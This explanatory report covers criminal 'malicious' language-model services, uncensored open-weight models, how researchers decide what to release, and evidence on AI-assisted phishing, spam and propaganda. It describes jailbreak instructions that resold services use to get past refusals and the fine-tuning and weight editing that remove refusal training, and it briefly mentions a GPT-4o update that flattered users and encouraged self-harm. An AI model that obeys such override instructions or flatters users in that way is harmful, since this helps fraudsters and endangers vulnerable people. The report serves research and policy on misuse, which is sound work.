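# Malicious language models and how researchers decide what to release

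## What malicious language models are and what researchers release

A malicious language model is a language model, or a service running on one, that somebody has built, altered or marketed for crime or deception. Sellers advertise these services on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram as chatbots that won't refuse to write scam emails or malware (software that damages computers or steals from them), and they usually charge a subscription. The services usually run on a model that a company or laboratory made for ordinary purposes. Security researchers also add to the supply, because studying attacks produces working tools, collections of harmful text and sometimes whole models. Researchers customarily publish what they produce, so each team has to decide what to release, to whom and in what form.

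### Weights, refusals and "uncensored" models

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the predictions better. A large model has billions of weights, stored in a set of files. A saved copy of the weights that other people can run is called a checkpoint. Developers share checkpoints on websites such as Hugging Face, where others can download them.

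An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as examples, and keeps the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Claude and most GPT models are neither, because customers can use them only through the developer's servers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its medical notes to draft new ones in the hospital's style. Developers use the same technique for refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, gives the standard example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into handing over passwords or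 money, and ChatGPT answers that it can't help. Like the model's other behaviour, refusal is stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove it with more fine-tuning.

An uncensored model is one that has no refusal training, or whose refusal training no longer works, whatever its maker's purpose. Cisco Talos describes one that its makers pitch to corporate security teams, for defence as well as attack, and that criminals also like. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, one of which had over 19 million downloads. They counted models that never had safeguards alongside models that somebody had stripped of them, and the one with 19 million downloads is a general-purpose model whose maker published it without moderation. Their figure is therefore a count of models without safeguards, not of criminal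 products.

### What sits behind a criminal brand

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses "malicious" only for models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes", whose makers removed the safety limits during training. Much of what criminals sell doesn't meet that definition, so the wider one, which includes anything marketed for crime, fits the market better. The wider definition covers three rather different products.

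The first kind is a commercial chatbot resold under a criminal name. The seller passes customers' requests to a model run by a company such as Google or OpenAI, so the business doesn't depend on anyone releasing weights. The seller may also add a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's refusals. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services from 2023, found two that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

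An open-weight model with its refusals removed is available only because someone decided to publish it. Often there were two such decisions, because the developer released the original weights and a hobbyist or researcher then released the altered version. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports on a subscription service whose seller claimed a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not confirm this and judged, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen. Its researchers added that many sellers who make such claims are probably offering a fine-tuned open model or just a set of custom instructions, because few have the expertise, data and computing power to train a new model.

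Other malicious models are trained on criminal material, such as malware code or collections of scam letters. WormGPT, the service that made the idea famous in 2023, was reportedly built by further training an open model called GPT-J on malware data. The evidence for this training is its creator's advertising. A gang could in theory train a model from scratch without using anyone's released weights, but Google finds that criminals struggle to develop custom models and use mature ones instead. In practice, then, models of this kind also start from published weights, and they may use published datasets too.

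Real services do not always fit these descriptions. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University read the leaked code of a "hacker AI" and found an open model from the French developer Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. It answered from public articles on cybersecurity and had none of the advertised automatic scanning or virus-writing. Some sellers have no product at all. When Cisco Talos negotiated for access to one well-known service, the seller provided a login that did not work and then asked for more money.

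This affects how much blame a release deserves. Anyone who cites the criminal market as an argument against open weights has to specify which part of it they mean, because the resold chatbots would continue even if every laboratory stopped publishing. A service that does use an open model, like the one with the Mistral model, may have gained very little from it.

Some misuse has a political motive. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, such as a government office running a network of fake local commentators. Google found users from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia producing political satire and propaganda with Gemini, again a hosted model with unreleased weights.

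### What security research produces, and why people publish it

An artefact is anything a research project could release, such as a checkpoint, code, a tool, a dataset or a written method. The *Call for AEC Members* from USENIX Security, one of the field's main conferences, is addressed to the volunteers who check such material, and its list includes software, hardware, raw measurements, survey results, models, test suites and benchmarks. A single study of misuse can produce several artefacts. Lin and colleagues published 182 jailbreak prompts with their 2024 study, plus 45 prompts that criminals had used for malicious code and phishing. For the later survey, they planned to release the list of uncensored models they had found and the scripts for finding more. A hosting site could use such a list to remove those models, but anyone who wanted an uncensored model could also use it to find one.

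Researchers still have good reasons to publish. The oldest is to let others repeat the work and check whether it holds. Language models have made this harder. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that experiments on closed or constantly changing models depend on the company that runs them, because researchers cannot freeze or recreate the exact model they tested. A published checkpoint avoids this problem because it does not change. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) gives some idea of how much checking the field needs. It reviews all 72 peer-reviewed papers using language models at leading security and software engineering venues in 2023 and 2024, and identifies nine common pitfalls. The papers openly discussed only 15.7 percent of the instances that the reviewers found. Even with open weights, nobody can repeat a model's training without the training data and code.

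Defenders want the material as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that security teams can run open-weight models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities, respond to break-ins, and rehearse attacks with the same tools that attackers have. Some safety research also needs the weights, because it examines what happens inside a model and not just its output. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework jointly with the consultancy Concordia AI, so it has an interest in the case for releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for the argument about research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, where they note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the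 frontier.

Researchers also release material for credit, a less noble but strong motive. Conferences award an "Artifacts Available" badge to papers whose authors have posted their material publicly. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not share their artefacts face rejection, even after reviewers have conditionally accepted the paper. The conference's 2026 call for artefacts allows exceptions when licences, confidentiality agreements or ethical concerns prevent full sharing, and mentions zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) as a possible case. Authors must justify what they withhold and still publish the rest. Researchers therefore cannot truthfully claim that the conference forced them to release something dangerous.

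The last reason is access for people outside large companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a university group, or a developer working in a language that no large company supports, can only build on what others release. Lambert adds that some supporters of openness have commercial aims, and that others distrust having a few firms control the technology. Openness in general has these benefits, but they do not settle whether a particular collection of scam scripts needs to be public.

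### Why a release is hard to take back

A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, and every request passes through them. The owner can ask customers who they are, watch for abuse, filter what goes in and out, and close accounts. When Google found out that Xanthorox was using its models, it disabled the accounts. A downloaded model runs wherever the person who downloaded it chooses. That person can leave out any filters the developer ships with it, because they are separate software. The developer generally won't find out about any of this.

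Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If similar problems had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

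Removing a model from the main websites helps a little. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misusers, who will not search for a copy, but not to determined ones. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Licences are even less effective, and at least a quarter of the uncensored open models behind the web applications in the same survey were being used in breach of their terms. Repairs are similarly limited, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

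Companies have only partial control over the models they host, because criminals steal paying customers' access keys and find new jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. Downloading a model also doesn't guarantee being able to run it. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill that the main worry is well-resourced actors. Cisco Talos gives the cost of running big models at home as one reason many criminals prefer to abuse legitimate services. But a local uncensored model keeps working for as long as somebody has the hardware, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak overnight.

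Datasets and methods are also hard to withdraw once released. A dataset can be copied as easily as a checkpoint, and readers still know a method after its paper is withdrawn. Academic publishing rules also favour permanence. For the badge, secartifacts' *Submission instructions* require a permanent link on an archive such as Zenodo and do not accept a personal website, where an author could quietly take the files down. Permanent links help others replicate the work, but they also keep files available when releasing them was a mistake.

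Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can withdraw a model once it is open. This favours waiting when a team is unsure and expects to learn something soon, although defenders and poorer laboratories go without the model in the meantime.

### The order of the decision

A sensible decision about what to release starts with evidence of how earlier releases reached criminals and what fraudsters, spammers and propagandists gained from them. Researchers then consider how much each part of their own work would help someone who wanted to misuse it, since a finished checkpoint saves far more work than a description of how to make one.

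Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. A collection of scam emails copied from a public archive adds almost none, while a tool that automates something no available tool can do may add a lot. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate, so a series of releases that each look harmless can together leave the world noticeably worse off.

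If the artefact is a model, the developer tests it before release. In a hostile fine-tuning test, the developer tries to retrain the model for harm and measures how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. If the result is bad, the team may change the model or its training data.

It makes sense to choose the form of release only after that. Besides publishing everything or nothing, researchers can use staged release or gated access. Staged release means publishing smaller or weaker versions first and watching for misuse before publishing the rest, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Gated access means giving an artefact only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or are approved. For example, a laboratory might send its phishing dataset only to researchers who sign an agreement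 not to pass it on.

Ethics reviewers and lawyers need to see the plan while the team can still change it. Coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, also needs to happen before publication. For example, a researcher who finds a new jailbreak reports it to the model's developer and allows time for a repair before publishing. After release, the team can watch for misuse, answer reports and withdraw what it still controls.

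## How released models become criminal services

WormGPT is the usual example of a published model that became a criminal product. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had put online for anyone to download. According to Unit 42, the developer allegedly trained it further on material that included malware code, phishing templates and write-ups of software attacks. In mid-2023 WormGPT went on sale on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, for about €109 a month. Its advertising offered fluent scam emails and ready-made malicious code.

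First, a developer publishes a model's weights. Somebody downloads them, alters them so that the model stops refusing requests, and uploads the altered copy to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. A seller runs that copy on a server behind a chat page, gives it a menacing name and advertises it on forums and Telegram. The buyer pays, often in cryptocurrency, and types in requests. Some of these steps are not always needed. GPT-J had no refusal training to remove, and a buyer with a good enough computer can download an altered copy and run it without a seller.

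WormGPT did not make much money. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses it used in *Malla*, their study of criminal services, and found 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* dates the project's closure to August, so customers apparently kept paying after it shut. The developer blamed media attention for the closure and conceded in the same announcement that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak.

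### From WormGPT to MessiahGPT

Others kept using the name after the original product ended. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, describe countless copycats and think it very unlikely that any of them shares anything technical with the original. The sellers of one copycat ask the public to invest in a "next-generation" model and claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers two later products. One, advertised in February 2025, passed its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, with instructions to ignore Grok's restrictions.

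Unit 42 tested another successor, WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025. When asked, it wrote a working script to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, as well as a ransom note. Its developers won't say whether they trained a model or jailbroke somebody else's. Unit 42 classed it as a purpose-built malicious model, along with a free tool on the code-sharing site GitHub whose creator claims to use a custom model. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the free tool relies on commercial services, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. A security company's description of a product as a "malicious model" can therefore rest on little more than the seller's account.

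The sellers of two services from 2026 make stronger claims. Luciferus appeared in August on Exploit, a Russian-language forum, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Its seller also offers a private model trained on the customer's own data. Markovic reports that Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Luciferus returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The test shows that the service answers such requests, but not whether its malware works, because the researchers did not run the code.

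MessiahGPT is sold on BreachForums, a forum best known for stolen data. According to *Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security company Trellix, its operator claims to have trained a model from scratch on unfiltered material, including dark web archives, and lists ransomware, phishing kits, fraud guides and plans for physical attacks among its uses. Trellix could not verify the technical claims. Training a competitive model from scratch is very expensive, which is hard to reconcile with a starting price of $8 a month. A slightly altered open-weight model would be a much cheaper way to offer the same service, but nobody has published evidence of what MessiahGPT runs on.

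| Service | Price | Seller's claim | What researchers found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | about €109 a month | GPT-J with training on malware data | Paid, but received no access | Lin and colleagues |
| FraudGPT, 2023 | about €90 a month | Malicious code, scam emails and scam sites | Paid, but received no access | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | $300 a month | Uncensored model on its own machines | Signs of mainstream models such as Google's | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
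| WormGPT 4, 2025 | $50 a month, or $220 for life | An AI "without boundaries" | Writes working scripts; model unknown | Unit 42 |
| Luciferus, 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to about $47 on its website | Its own model with 120 billion parameters | Possibly Qwen, with low confidence | Markovic |
| MessiahGPT, 2026 | from $8 a month, after 50 free requests | Model trained from scratch without limits | Service is live; model unknown | Trellix |

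Monthly prices for the cheapest services have fallen since 2023. Possible reasons include stronger free models and competition from stolen and resold access. Trellix found a trader buying stolen Claude logins in bulk for 50 cents to $35 each, and a reseller offering commercial models at 65 percent below the official price. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded at the end of 2025 that jailbroken commercial models still dominated the market and that models truly built by criminals were absent. They also judged that no uncensored model people can run at home was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. The pattern continued into 2026. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that a chatbot sold to criminals as having "no filters, no guardrails" was resold access to Grok. Luciferus is an exception if Sophos is right about Qwen.

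### What ran behind the services of 2023

*Malla* covers many more products, although it describes the market in 2023. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked what remained by hand, which left 25 relevant listings advertising 14 services.

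Of the 212 malicious services the study counted, 198 (93 percent) were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The other 14 were products sold in underground markets. To find the free chatbots, the researchers searched the two sites for suspicious descriptions and sent each candidate requests for malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of three answers to a request was usable.

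The researchers examined nine of the 14 services. Two sellers gave them free copies, and they bought the other seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service took their money and delivered nothing, while another seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

Only three of the 212, one paid service and two free chatbots, ran on open-weight models. Of the free chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, and most of the others used Claude or GPT-4. By this count, published weights hardly mattered to the criminal market of 2023, though Poe and FlowGPT offer a fixed choice of models, so the free chatbots reflect what those sites supplied more than what criminals would have picked. The count also leaves out WormGPT, the best-known service said to use an open model, because the researchers never got access to it.

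Identifying a hidden model can also be difficult. For three paid services, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers, with 87 percent precision in testing. The classifier matched one service to GPT-3.5, and the name GPT-3.5 also appeared in that service's network traffic. Yet the 2025 survey of uncensored models, which has the same lead author, repeats a report that the service used GPT-J. The GPT-3.5 attribution is more convincing because the traffic supports it.

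Three of the paid services used older OpenAI models that had little or no refusal training but were available only through OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, all three services stopped working.

### How well the services worked

Lin and colleagues sent 31 harmful requests to each of the nine services, three times each. The best service wrote malicious code that compiled (could be turned from source code into a program) in two thirds of its answers, and the worst did so in 5 percent. Antivirus scanners missed nearly all the code that compiled. The researchers then tested the services on two known flaws in a real piece of software. Of 50 attempts, 22 produced code that compiled, but none succeeded. Some of the code did work on a training program full of deliberate weaknesses, so the services could reproduce a general type of attack but could not adapt it to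 a particular target.

The results for phishing emails were just as uneven. One service wrote readable emails every time and got two thirds of them past a spam filter, largely because they were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words that the filter looks for. No other service got more than 27 percent through, and four got none through. When asked for scam websites, one service produced a working page that scanners did not flag in every case, while the others did so at most a third of the time.

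The team also showed a mix of emails and websites to 83 people. Participants recognised 78 percent of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of those from before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The AI-written emails more often made urgent demands for account details, which made people suspicious. However, participants marked more than a third of the genuine emails as phishing. The researchers had also removed sender addresses and links, which people normally use to judge a message. The test compares the quality of the text and does not measure how many people a real campaign would fool.

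Price was a poor guide to quality. A $10 product beat one that cost $120 a month at all three tasks. These scores are for models from 2023, and a seller today can start from a far stronger one. They still show why a service shouldn't be judged by its advertising, since all nine sellers advertised malicious code and several of their services could barely produce it.

### Counting uncensored models by their ancestry

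*Malla* started from criminal products and worked back to the models, whereas Lin and colleagues started from the models in their 2025 survey. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 models by June 2024, too many to install and test, so the researchers inferred what each one was like from the model it came from and the datasets used to train it, which its page often names. A model made by training an uncensored model on a collection of harmful answers is probably uncensored too, even if its page does not mention refusals.

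To apply this idea at scale, they drew a network in which every model and dataset is a point and a line connects each one to whatever somebody made from it. They labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets by reading their descriptions, then trained a program to work out the remaining labels. The program first turns each page into a list of numbers, h. It then updates the list for each point v using its neighbours u:

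h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here W is a table of numbers that training adjusts, and αᵥᵤ sets how much each neighbour counts. A last step converts the new list into a probability that the model is uncensored. The program labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models this way.

The program reached a precision of nearly 99 percent on models whose labels were already known, compared with 83 percent for a simple keyword search. But those labels came from what developers had written about their own models, so the score mainly measures how well the program reproduces those descriptions. A better check is to send the models harmful requests. The researchers tried 55 such requests on 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored, and reported that all 84 were uncensored.

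The check supports the method but has limits. The researchers picked 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model and then added the models these came from, so the 84 are not a simple random sample. Even in a simple random sample of 84, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5 percent, or some 400 of the 11,598. The label "uncensored" predicts a large difference in behaviour, but many uncensored models still refuse some requests. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the harmful requests on average, against 23 percent for a comparison group with safeguards. On fraud and deception, the figures were 79 and 25 percent.

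### What the big numbers leave out

The researchers gathered most of the 17,104 models by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), so they were likely to find a high share of uncensored models. The two thirds they found (11,598) therefore does not represent the site as a whole. The number of uncensored models on the site could also be higher than 11,598, because the researchers did not examine most of the site and some developers hide what their models do.

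Three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. One popular model can have many such copies, so the total overstates the number of meaningfully different models. Of the total, 1,620 were made by fine-tuning or training on uncensored data, 744 by merging several models into one, and 548 by directly editing the weights to suppress refusals. The compressed copies add few new abilities, but they help misusers by making a model easier to run at home.

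Download counts are even easier to misread. The survey found 25 models with over a million downloads each, but the ten most downloaded are mostly ordinary base models, which developers publish for others to build on, or general chat models. Mistral-7B leads with almost 20 million downloads, and two of its sister models have over 10 million each. EleutherAI's GPT-J and three versions of its GPT-Neo are also in the top ten. Based on the survey's averages, these ten models account for about 47 percent of all the downloads it counted. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, let alone how many criminals do, because one company's automated system can download the same model repeatedly.

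A third of the 11,598 models had also spread to other platforms. Smaller sites often copy popular material from Hugging Face to attract users, and one site, OpenCSG, held 2,473 of the 3,826 copied models. The copying therefore isn't evidence that criminals were passing models around. Hugging Face, which mostly acts on users' reports, had marked only about 17 percent of the 11,598 as not suitable for all audiences.

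Lin and colleagues then looked for services that used these models. They began with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored output, narrowed them to 188, and identified models behind 65. Of these, 52 used uncensored open-weight models.

| What the 52 applications offered | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Erotic or similar role-play | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Hacking help or malicious code | 10 |
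| Erotic or similar stories | 8 |

Some applications appear in more than one row, and no row covers fraud. Some of the role-play is a serious matter, since one service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly carried prompts about child sexual abuse. But someone deciding whether to publish a collection of scam emails can learn little from the popularity of erotic chatbots. The hacking row is more relevant, but it includes services that present themselves as tools for security professionals.

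The 52 applications used 98 uncensored open-weight models, and 25 of those models, or 25.5 percent, had licences that did not allow the applications' commercial use of them. The share is higher by application, at 25 of the 52. These figures count breaches of commercial-use restrictions, so they do not show that criminals were using a quarter of the models.

### Doubtful buyers and fake products

Many of the intended customers have been unimpressed. Sophos read four criminal forums in 2023 and found that AI was a minor topic. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Users called language models overrated and poor at writing malware, and some worried that security software would detect AI-written code more easily. One person tried the demo of a $90-a-month service and found that it still refused requests. Another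 asked whether the seller was offering anything more than a jailbreak.

Some of the doubters suspected outright fraud, and they had grounds. Users on two forums called WormGPT a scam, and others said the same of FraudGPT. Cisco Talos tried and failed to get access to FraudGPT, and found several other people whom the seller had cheated. Criminals are easy targets for this kind of fraud because they can't easily go to the police. But *Malla* reports steadily positive reviews for four of the services, so some buyers thought what they got was worth the money.

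Sophos warns that its reading of the forums does not represent all criminals, and opinions may have changed as the models improved. The forums Trellix watched in 2026 had services with published prices, regular updates and, in some cases, customer reviews. Even so, the seller of a $100-a-month hacking assistant tells customers that the product is "a tool, not a wizard" and that serious work takes skill.

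Low-skilled criminals have the most to gain from a product that does the work for them, but they are ill-equipped to judge or fix its output. A security specialist in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes many of them as teenagers or people trying to support their families, who run a script and hope it works. Sophos saw beginners who could not get past a model's refusals or understand the errors in the code they received.

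More capable users may not need a seller. In their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. About 20 advertised a product, and in the others experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative from free models. Someone who follows that advice pays nobody and sends no requests to an outside company. Counts of criminal services exclude them, so the small number of paid services traced to open weights does not measure how many criminals run open-weight models on their own machines.

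## What fraud, spam and influence operations have gained

Counts of criminal services and uncensored models show what is available, but not how much users gain from it. A language model can make deceptive text cheaper to produce and more convincing. Neither effect necessarily increases harm, because a fraudster still needs targets and a way to collect the money, and a propagandist still needs readers. There is strong evidence that language models make production cheaper, and phishing trials show that machine-written text can deceive people well. But very little evidence connects language models to a measurable rise in losses or a change in votes.

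### Phishing trials

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which researchers sent 101 volunteers deceptive emails with harmless links and counted who clicked. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Their tool used hosted models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look up each target online, write a profile and compose an email to match. Of the people who received these emails, 54 percent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56 percent for emails that the tool drafted and a person could correct, and 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails with no tailoring.

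Each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three quarters. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the tool is as effective as an expert, but much better evidence that tailored emails beat generic ones. Tailoring is an old technique, but the tool makes it cheaper because an expert has to research each victim by hand. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. They calculated that figure from costs and click rates, not from records of criminals' profits.

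The models seem to have improved quickly. In a trial with 112 participants that Heiding and colleagues published in 2023, 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69 to 79 percent clicked on emails that experts designed by hand. In 2025, Heiding and Lermen tested emails from commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent fell for one. That trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that such emails work on some people but not that they work better than what scammers already send.

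These results look very different from those of *Malla*, where participants spotted AI-written phishing more often than older phishing, but those emails weren't written for a particular reader. The trials by Heiding and colleagues used hosted services, so they don't show how well a smaller model on a fraudster's own computer would do.

### Fraud outside the laboratory

Real attackers have used language models to automate more than writing phishing emails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to run most of its phishing. Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, and one of the group's phishing platforms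 obtained mail records from at least eight.

The group was after secrets rather than money, but a fraudster has to do much of the same work. What the group achieved against the eight organisations doesn't show how much Claude helped, because we don't know how many break-ins the same people would have managed without a model. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group that broke into organisations long before it had such help.

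Commercial scammers use hosted models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. According to OpenAI, organised groups rarely stick to one kind of scam and use whichever story suits the situation. A chatbot suits this approach because it can switch between roles, such as a lonely widower and a police officer, and write in whatever language the victim reads.

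Reported losses are rising, but it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion for 2024, a third more than for 2023. Losses had already climbed from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022. Phishing and related impersonation drew the most complaints in 2024, about 193,000, but accounted for only about $70 million in losses. The largest losses came from investment fraud, at $6.6 billion, and business email compromise, at $2.8 billion, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay a false invoice.

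Both of the expensive categories depend on persuasive messages, so language models could matter a great deal in them. But victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, and criminals have no reason to disclose it. The reported total for all fraud also depends on cryptocurrency prices, the number of scam centres and how willing people are to report it.

### Spam

Sending spam cost almost nothing before language models existed, and a spammer could send one template to millions of addresses. Language models therefore save spammers less on writing than they save spear phishers. Spammers gain more from being able to vary their messages, because a filter trained to recognise one message may miss a hundred rewordings of it.

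Spammers have adopted language models. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. They trained detectors to recognise machine-written text, treating emails from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. By April 2025, the detectors classed about 51 percent of spam as machine-written, but only about 14 percent of business email compromise messages. The difference makes sense, since a short message to one accountant about one invoice takes less writing than a bulk advertisement.

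These percentages measure the share of malicious emails that a model wrote or polished. They don't measure whether the emails reached more inboxes or earned more money, and Barracuda had caught every email in the collection. They also don't distinguish hosted from open-weight models, because a finished email doesn't reliably show where the model ran.

### A propaganda network with its own models

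The best evidence that misusers run open-weight models themselves comes from influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023) raised the possibility that propagandists would adapt smaller models for tasks such as persuasion. By 2025, CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that look like news outlets, appeared to be doing something similar. It spreads stories for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. In September 2025, Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, attributed CopyCop's articles to "self-hosted, uncensored" models from Meta's Llama 3 family. It listed three likely candidates: a standard Llama model and two copies that other people had retrained to remove refusals.

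*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) tested this attribution. It compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's websites with 2,385 human-written articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Another language model searched the propaganda for traces of the operators' instructions left in the published text. It flagged 238 articles, or 9 percent, spread over 50 of the websites. In some, the model that wrote the text introduced itself as an expert with over 30 years of experience. Others contained stray English or comments about the task.

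One article included a checklist in which the model reported on ten instructions. The instructions told it to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out mentions of other media, condemn President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and write positively about Putin. Leaks like these are strong evidence that a model wrote the articles, although nobody compared the automatic count with a human one. They also suggest that nobody read the articles before publishing them.

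To find out which model wrote the text, Icard and colleagues used a method that relies on a habit of language models. When a model rewrites a text, it tends to change machine-written sentences less than human ones. The researchers had seven models rewrite both collections and measured how similar each rewrite was to its original:

similarity = 1 − d / m

Here d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, and m is the length of the longer text. If turning a 1,000-character article into its rewrite takes 300 changes, and the rewrite is no longer than the original, the similarity is 0.7. If a Llama model wrote the propaganda, Llama models should change it less than they change the newspaper articles.

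All three suspected Llama models showed this pattern, which supports Insikt Group's finding. But so did two models from the French Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and one of them showed it most strongly of all. Google's Gemma showed the reverse, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues therefore conclude that Mistral models may have been involved as well. The test also couldn't have identified a hosted model such as ChatGPT, because all seven models tested have published weights. The claim that CopyCop ran its own models therefore still rests mainly on Insikt Group's investigation.

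CopyCop's models produced plenty of text, but it was not very good. Nearly 10 percent of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, versus 2.5 percent of the newspaper articles. The propaganda was vaguer and more negative, and only 11 percent of its sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in the newspapers. Some of this was deliberate, since the checklist told the model to remove references to other media.

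Other research also finds larger gains in quantity than in quality. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website before and after it adopted AI. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were as persuasive as the older ones. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale in the influence campaigns they studied, whereas researchers had expected it to make such operations more sophisticated.

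### The "false front" operations

Two operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 got further than most. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. A false front is an organisation or person that looks independent but serves somebody else. Both operations used ChatGPT, a hosted model.

Dark Clark worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its front was the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank with an invented leader, Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre hired local researchers who wrote much of what it published and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and the scripts of fake audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed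 employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

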